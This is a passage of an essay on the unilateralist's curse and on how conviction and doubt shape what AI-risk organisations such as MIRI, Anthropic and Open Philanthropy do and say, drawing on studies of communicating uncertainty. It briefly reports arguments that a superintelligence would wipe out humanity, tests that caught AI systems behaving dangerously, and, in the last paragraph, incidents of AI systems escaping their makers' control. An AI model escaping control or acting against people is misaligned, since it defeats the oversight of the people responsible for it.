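The last row of the table shows the reverse of the curse, in which one pessimist can stop something good. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agreed to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but a single giantess refused. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can likewise veto a resolution. When everyone has a veto, a good act with a value of +1 fails 58% of the time, the same rate at which a harmful act goes ahead when anyone may act alone. Under the principle of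 conformity, people should therefore also be reluctant to use a veto.

### Would conformity silence warnings?

Acting alone has sometimes turned out well. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the others with access presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. As *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out, Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle.

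They reply that we may remember the dissidents who were right and forget those who were wrong. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote that included outsiders. This makes the principle more flexible but easier to abuse, because someone who wants to act can look for a group that would approve. Their best reply is that other pressures may already have made people too reluctant to act alone, in which case the curse would have brought the amount of dissent closer to the ideal. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) raises a similar possibility about the present, that people who already conform by instinct may conform too much if they also follow a deliberate rule. Bostrom and colleagues think this is less of a problem in modern science, which rewards originality.

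The model's assumptions are also least realistic for warnings. Suppose six employees know that their laboratory has concealed an accident, and five think telling the public would do more harm than good. All five might lose their jobs if the laboratory closed, so their judgments are biased and not independent. The sixth has much less reason to defer to them than the table implies.

Other people's inaction is evidence against acting only if they considered acting. A twenty-first laboratory should hesitate if twenty others studied a release and rejected it, but if nobody else has thought of it, their inaction is almost no evidence. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse is not a problem for every group whose members can act alone, because rational agents would allow for it and largely avoid it. The calculation for four cautious agents supports this,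 although it assumes that they know how many others there are and how wrong they tend to be.

### Acts that nobody can undo

The curse does the most damage when an act is irreversible, because the first mistake is final. Bostrom and colleagues say the problem is milder when people can undo the act, though they may still waste effort undoing it or fail to notice the harm in time. Suppose a bad release would do 100 units of damage if it were permanent, but 5 if someone could stop it at the first sign of trouble. With five laboratories acting independently, the expected damage is 58 units if the release is permanent and about 3 if it isn't.

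Most research and criticism is closer to the reversible case. If one scientist in twenty overrates an idea and studies it, she may waste a few years, but the other nineteen learn from her results. If most ulcer researchers had needed to agree before anyone looked for bacteria, Marshall and Warren might never have started. An unfair criticism can damage someone's reputation, but its target can usually answer it, and readers can compare the two.

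But publishing some research does harm that can't be undone. In another of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think it is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread. The six pandemic researchers might face a similar choice. They don't need anyone's permission to publish figures on laboratory accidents, even if most virologists think their conclusions are absurd. But if their strongest evidence is a method for making a virus deadlier, they should not publish it just because they are convinced that it would help, since they could not take it back.

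## How do conviction and doubt change what a project does and says?

Suppose the six pandemic researchers agree not to publish anything that could help someone make a virus deadlier. They still need to plan their next five years and decide how to describe the danger to other people. If they are sure that laboratory accidents are the main threat, all six can work on accidents. Otherwise, they might also study natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks, knowing that some of this work will probably be wasted. Organisations that work on AI have tried both approaches and publicly explained why, so we can compare their reasons with what happened next.

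### MIRI's bets

MIRI has held strong views throughout its history, but they have changed. According to its January 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", a small set of mathematical questions about how an ideal agent should reason and choose.

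In 2017 MIRI made a larger bet by looking for a new way to build powerful AI, one whose thinking people could follow. Most modern AI systems learn through gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a program until its errors shrink. Nobody designs the result in detail, so nobody fully understands it. MIRI kept most of its work on the new approach secret. In late 2019 it expected to have 20 researchers by February 2020 and to hire about ten more by the end of 2021.

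A year later MIRI changed course. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the project.

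MIRI's leaders added that this failure had not made them any less pessimistic about other people's approaches. One failure is weak evidence about someone's judgment in a field where most projects fail, so this was not necessarily stubborn. Suppose good judges of research pick projects that succeed 30% of the time, and poor judges pick projects that succeed 10% of the time. If you began by thinking MIRI's leaders were equally likely to be either, one failure should lower your estimate of the chance that they are good judges from 50% to about 44%. Outsiders couldn't learn much more from the episode, because they hadn't seen the research.

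After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI announced in 2024 that it would put policy and communication ahead of research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It had lost hope that alignment research would succeed in time, and the public reaction to ChatGPT and to Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* had been better than it expected. But it described its policy work as "very unlikely to save us", and chose it because every other plan seemed even less likely to succeed. MIRI was nearly certain about the danger but had very little confidence in its own plan, which explains how it could change its work so often despite such firm beliefs.

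Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, recorded her disagreement with the change in a footnote. She thought that research was what MIRI did best in the long run, and that well-grounded technical arguments aimed at regulators, government advisers and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

A commenter on the announcement thought MIRI had given up on research too early. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, because they all assumed that absolute rest existed. They might have concluded that the problem was hopeless, when they only had the wrong concepts. This is a serious objection to relying on one view,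 because a small group that fails to solve a problem is badly placed to tell whether the problem is very hard or its members are all making the same mistake.

MIRI's new strategy has attracted money. In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years and raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it wanted. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which helped triple its reserves. About 195 of the fundraiser's 350 donors had not given before. When readers of the fundraising appeal asked how they should judge its plans, MIRI answered that its past was a poor guide, apart from the book it had just published, because it intended to try things it had never done.

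Its technical staff have also drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that countries halt dangerous advances in AI but keep the safe applications they already have. In late 2026 MIRI was publishing memos for policymakers, including one that collects statements by Chinese officials who are open to cooperation on AI. Governments have not agreed to a halt, so it is too early to say whether this strategy will do better than the last one.

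### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic, which builds some of the most powerful AI systems, justified its plans by pointing to how little anyone knows. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) conceded that almost everyone who has claimed to be working on one of the biggest developments in history has been wrong, "often laughably so". In 2010, khafra had put Yudkowsky in the same reference class. Anthropic added that its work on AI might have biased it, but it still thought there was enough evidence that AI could soon transform the world to justify serious preparation.

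The company then described three possible situations. In the optimistic one, existing methods are already largely enough to make advanced AI safe, and the main risks are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people can't control a system much more intelligent than they are, so they shouldn't build one. Anthropic wanted a portfolio of research that would help in all three. Better safety methods would matter most in the intermediate case. In the pessimistic case, the failure of those methods would be evidence that the problem can't be solved, and the company would use that evidence to warn the world.

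Anthropic also gave reasons for working with the most powerful models. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles. If large models are dangerous, people will also need evidence from large models to show it.

A financial portfolio is safer than a single share partly because buying one share doesn't make the others lose value. Anthropic's portfolio lacks this property, because building powerful models can make the pessimistic case worse. Suppose the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases have chances of 40%, 40% and 20%. In the intermediate case, the company's research lowers the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 25%. In the pessimistic case, its competition with other companies leaves less time to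 stop, which raises the risk from 60% to 70%. The research removes two percentage points of risk overall and the competition adds two, so the company has no net effect on the risk. It would reduce the risk if the intermediate case had a 50% chance and the pessimistic case 10%, but increase it if each had a 30% chance.

Anthropic didn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, so readers couldn't do this calculation with the company's own numbers. In *Anthropic*, Matuschak complained about a related gap, saying he found no discussion of the enormous incentives that founders, funders and employees would have to speed up, or of how other laboratories would react to Anthropic's actions.

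The plan also relies on learning which scenario is real. But Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. If so, years of well-behaved models would be about equally likely in either scenario and wouldn't help tell them apart. The company concluded that it should act as if the pessimistic scenario might be true unless it had enough evidence against it. This is a sensible rule, but someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the company has a financial interest in that decision.

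MIRI's staff don't regard this as modesty. Stewart and Bensinger (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, report that three of their colleagues found dangerous gaps in the companies' safety frameworks and blame the industry's "systematic overconfidence". A company that says it doesn't know whether its AI will be safe, and proceeds slowly, is still betting that it will notice danger in time to turn back.

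### What happened to the promises

To guard against this problem, Anthropic planned in 2023 to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. It made the public commitment that September in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, where it pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

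Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it now relies on published roadmaps for safety work and reports on risk. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for this change is that if one company stops and its rivals don't, the world may get the same dangerous systems a few months later from people who care less about safety. But the company could have made that argument in 2023, when it also had rivals. The pledge was valuable because it set in advance the point at which doubt should override the case for continuing, and Anthropic withdrew it as its models were becoming much more capable.

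In September 2026 Anthropic strengthened the other safeguard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Later that month, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) covered discussions among AI companies about auditing each other.

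Evaluators who work inside a company can see things it would not choose to publish, which partly answers the complaint about its incentives. But unless they can also halt training, the company still decides what to do about their findings. By late 2026, critics who said Anthropic would use uncertainty as a reason to continue had one strong piece of evidence, the loss of the pledge to pause. The company's defenders could answer that its chief executive was asking the whole industry to slow down.

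### Dividing money between worldviews

A funder can respond to uncertainty differently because it doesn't have to build anything. Karnofsky explained Open Philanthropy's policy in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He used "worldview" to mean a set of connected beliefs about what matters and how to help. For example, one person may care most about people alive today, another about farm animals and a third about the very long future. Open Philanthropy decided to put substantial resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible, even if one of them seemed best.

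Part of the reason is that each extra dollar does less good as a cause receives more money. Suppose a funder with $100 million gives one worldview an 80% chance of being right and another 20%, with equal stakes. If every dollar did the same amount of good, all the money should go to the first. But if each doubling of a cause's budget adds the same amount of good, the best split is $80 million to the first and $20 million to the second. Karnofsky also wanted to build expertise in several causes, so that Open Philanthropy could move money between them if it changed its mind.

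If the second worldview implies that its cause matters 1,000 times more, the same formula gives it $99.6 million, even though the funder still thinks that worldview is probably wrong. Reserving a fair share for each worldview prevents this and also avoids Pascal's mugging, but the theory doesn't provide a way to decide what a fair share is.

Critics have attacked the policy from both directions. In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ariel Simnegar argued that Open Philanthropy's own estimates implied that most of its money for present-day problems should go to animals, so the division was protecting a less effective cause. The *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* welcomes a variety of approaches, but its signatories want the whole community, rather than a few funders, to choose them. That seems a fair point about diversification by a single organisation, because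 its staff can spread money over the worldviews they find plausible but won't fund one that none of them has thought of.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, still funds work on global health, farm animals and catastrophic risks. Coefficient's main donor, Moskovitz, also gave $10 million to MIRI. A funder who is unsure which plan will work can reasonably support some people who are sure, as long as the funder doesn't rely on them to say how much they should get. A field can gain from a few stubborn researchers in the same way.

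### A case for courage

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI explained why it had rejected advice to be more diplomatic, stay within the range of respectable opinion and save its credibility for when it was needed. Many other organisations already took that cautious approach, and people who worked for them often agreed with MIRI in private. MIRI also thought that audiences could tell when someone was trying to manage their reactions, and that a diluted message would lead to weak laws. It admitted that it was new to communications work and had very likely made some mistakes.

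Soares gave the fullest defence of this policy in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He wrote that people who worry about AI often talk about something else because they expect the real worry to sound absurd. He described a dinner with an elected official at which other guests dared to say only that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, and that AI might begin to improve itself and wipe out humanity in as little as three years.

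Soares uses "courage" to mean saying plainly what you think the problem is. He does not mean being rude or pretending to be more certain than you are. One of his examples is telling someone that the race toward superintelligence is "ridiculously risky" and that humanity shouldn't be running it. One of his examples of cowardice is someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone but speaks only about terrorists using it to make weapons.

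It is easy to confuse three things: how likely a speaker thinks the danger is, how confident she sounds, and whether she says what she believes. One of the pandemic researchers might have a credence of 0.07 and say firmly, "I think there is a 7% chance of this, and the government should close these laboratories." Her credence is low, but she sounds confident and says plainly what she believes. A colleague with a credence of 0.9 might talk only about improving the laboratories' paperwork, so nobody would learn what he believed. A third might also have a credence of 0.07 but announce that the disaster is coming, which would be plain but would misstate her view.

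Soares thought that people concerned about AI lose sight of this because they argue among themselves about whether the risk is 25% or 90%. In his view, when an official asks one of them how bad things are, that person answers hesitantly about the number and forgets to mention that both sides find the situation reckless. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, doubted that this happened often. He thought people should state their concerns plainly but not act as if a claim were obvious to a listener who had never heard it, something he finds annoying when people do it to him.

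Another commenter pointed out that a person's estimate of the risk can affect what they should ask for. Suppose a badly designed ban would halve the risk from AI but add 15 percentage points of other risk, for example by moving the research into secret military projects. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 90% should support the ban, because it removes 45 points. For someone at 25%, the ban removes only 12.5 points, less than it adds, so they should oppose it. Both can still honestly say that the companies are being reckless, but "this must stop" is a simpler message for the first person than for the second.

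### Did courage work?

Soares's main political example was SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its supporters to write explicitly about extinction. One of them, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because politicians treated it as ordinary regulation of a new industry. He wondered why anyone who expected extinction would ask for annual reports. That understated the bill, which also required developers to be able to shut down their models. But he recognised that he and his friend had each read the same events as support for what they already believed.

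Shlegeris thought a stronger bill would have been even less likely to pass. Soares remembered saying much the same at the time, but he had expected the stronger bill to improve the public conversation. He added that he might be remembering himself too favorably.

His other evidence was the response to the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before it came out, they sent it to seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. Almost everyone they reached through a distant personal connection also reacted well, including the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church. But few of the famous people they wrote to without any connection replied, and most elected officials and people who worked in AI declined to comment.

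These results suggest that a blunt message needn't put serious people off. They don't show that it works better than a cautious one, because nobody sent a cautious version of the book to a similar group. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* observes that each side of the dispute says what it sincerely thinks and also happens to find its own style the most persuasive. The people who favour moderate steps believe that moderation keeps important allies on their side, while MIRI believes that the public is tired of carefully tested messages.

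### The title without a "probably"

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies train AI systems without choosing the systems' goals in detail, so a superintelligence would probably want things that leave no room for people, and it would be able to get them. They ask governments to stop anyone from building one.

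The title is a conditional statement. Someone could be 95% sure that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone and think there is a 30% chance that humanity will refrain from building one. She would then put the chance of extinction at about 67%. But Yudkowsky's own estimates are very high. A New York Times reporter recalls in *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) that when they first met, Yudkowsky gave a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him.

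Much of the criticism was about this level of confidence. A largely sympathetic *Book Review* at LessWrong agreed with the thesis but would add "probably" before "dies". Collier was harsher in *More Was Possible*, writing that the book had examples that "don't quite make sense" and premises that it did not fully explain, and that it was less coherent than its authors' earlier work. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came from a reader who already took the danger seriously. He was disappointed not to find a detailed account of how modern AI works and why experts worry about it.

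Other reviewers separated the claim from the way the authors made it. Transformer's *Book Review* called the book a warning that people should heed but "a chore to read". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argued that only the correctness of the central claim mattered. Yudkowsky had wanted people to judge him this way since 2010.

Critics often ask how anyone can be so sure about something that has never happened. If the argument for extinction needed five independent steps, each would have to be 99.9% certain for the conclusion to be 99.5% certain, and few arguments about the future are that good. Soares has answered that we should instead multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for survival, because disaster can happen in many ways while survival requires several things to go right. If survival needed four independent successes, each with a 25% chance, its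 probability would be only 0.4%. The two sides disagree about which outcome is the default. Both calculations assume independence, but a competent government or an unexpectedly easy technical problem would make several of the successes more likely at once.

The chance to learn from failures matters just as much. If AI improves gradually, engineers can find problems in weak systems and fix them before building stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even gradual progress includes a first system that could kill everyone if it tried, and that methods tested only on weaker systems must work on that one at the first attempt. This argument makes the danger easier to believe, but it doesn't establish that the methods will fail, and most of the critics accept only that they might.

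Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that the book offers stories instead of testable evidence. The three run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute, though this doesn't make them wrong. One defender of the book answered that a logical argument can be sound without experiments. He added that when researchers catch AI systems behaving dangerously in a test, sceptics dismiss the test as artificial. Both sides could make progress by naming in advance a result that would change their minds, as participants in the 2023 forecasting project tried to do.

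In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, another defender welcomed detailed disputes about matters such as the speed of neurons, but thought that Collier had handled them worse than other critics. Since then, MIRI has used milder language in some of its work for policymakers. In May it wrote that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe" (MIRI 2026). Someone who puts the risk at 60% could agree with that sentence but not with the book's title. MIRI's sentence is still plain, so MIRI gave up very little by making it easier to agree with.

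### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Both sides make assumptions about how audiences react to doubt, and psychologists have tested some of them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. Some participants read a plain figure on a subject such as unemployment or immigration. Others also saw a numerical range around it, or a sentence saying that the true number might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and their source fell only slightly, and mostly among those who read the sentence rather than the range.

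Gaertig and Simmons's *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018) came closest to separating tone from credence. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people preferred confident advisers to those who said they were "not sure". But they did not mind advisers who gave a probability or a range, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice than the one who claimed certainty. Advisers therefore seem to gain from sounding confident, but not from claiming more certainty than they have.

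The kind of uncertainty also matters. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe and colleagues (2019) gave 1,174 Americans a forecast of rising sea levels. People trusted the scientists more if the forecast included both a best and a worst case. The advantage disappeared when the scientists added that unpredictable storms made it impossible to know the full effects. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed earlier experiments and found that uncertainty did the most harm when it took the form of disagreement among experts.

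This is bad news for anyone who wants to talk honestly about existential risk, because most of the uncertainty about it is of the harmful kinds. Experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, and nobody can give a best and worst case with much authority. An honest speaker can still follow some of the advice. Saying "I think there's about a one in four chance, and here is why" should do her less harm than saying "nobody really knows, but it could be serious."

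The message people trust more can also be the less persuasive one. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr and colleagues (2022) gave British participants either a one-sided message or a balanced one that admitted risks and uncertainties. On nuclear power, people found the balanced message more trustworthy, but those who read the one-sided message voted for nuclear power more often. On COVID-19 vaccines, the two messages did equally well on both measures. A campaigner who needs to win a vote next week might therefore choose the one-sided message, while a research institute that hopes people will still listen in ten years has more reason to choose the balanced one.

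An error that becomes public can reverse the advantage of confidence. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney et al., 2007) asked people to judge witnesses in an imaginary trial. A witness who was confident about everything seemed more believable at first. But after people learned that each witness had made a mistake, they preferred the one who had been less sure about the point she got wrong. One reader of MIRI's 2024 announcement similarly feared that if MIRI told everyone alignment was extremely hard and there then seemed to be progress, nobody would listen to its other warnings. Another reader answered that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people ought to trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. That is a fair standard, though MIRI would lose credibility even if the progress were an illusion.

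None of these experiments tested a forecast of human extinction, and most measured reactions within minutes. The closest thing to a public test came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger. According to Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers*, the discussion spread further than even experienced commentators on AI would have predicted, partly because fear is a simple story that holds people's attention. In one of the key messages, Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, put the risk of extinction at more than 10%. That is far below Yudkowsky's 99.5%, but it still alarmed a great many people. The estimate also came from inside a company building the technology, after a series of incidents in which AI systems had escaped their makers' control, so we can't tell how much of the reaction was due to the number.
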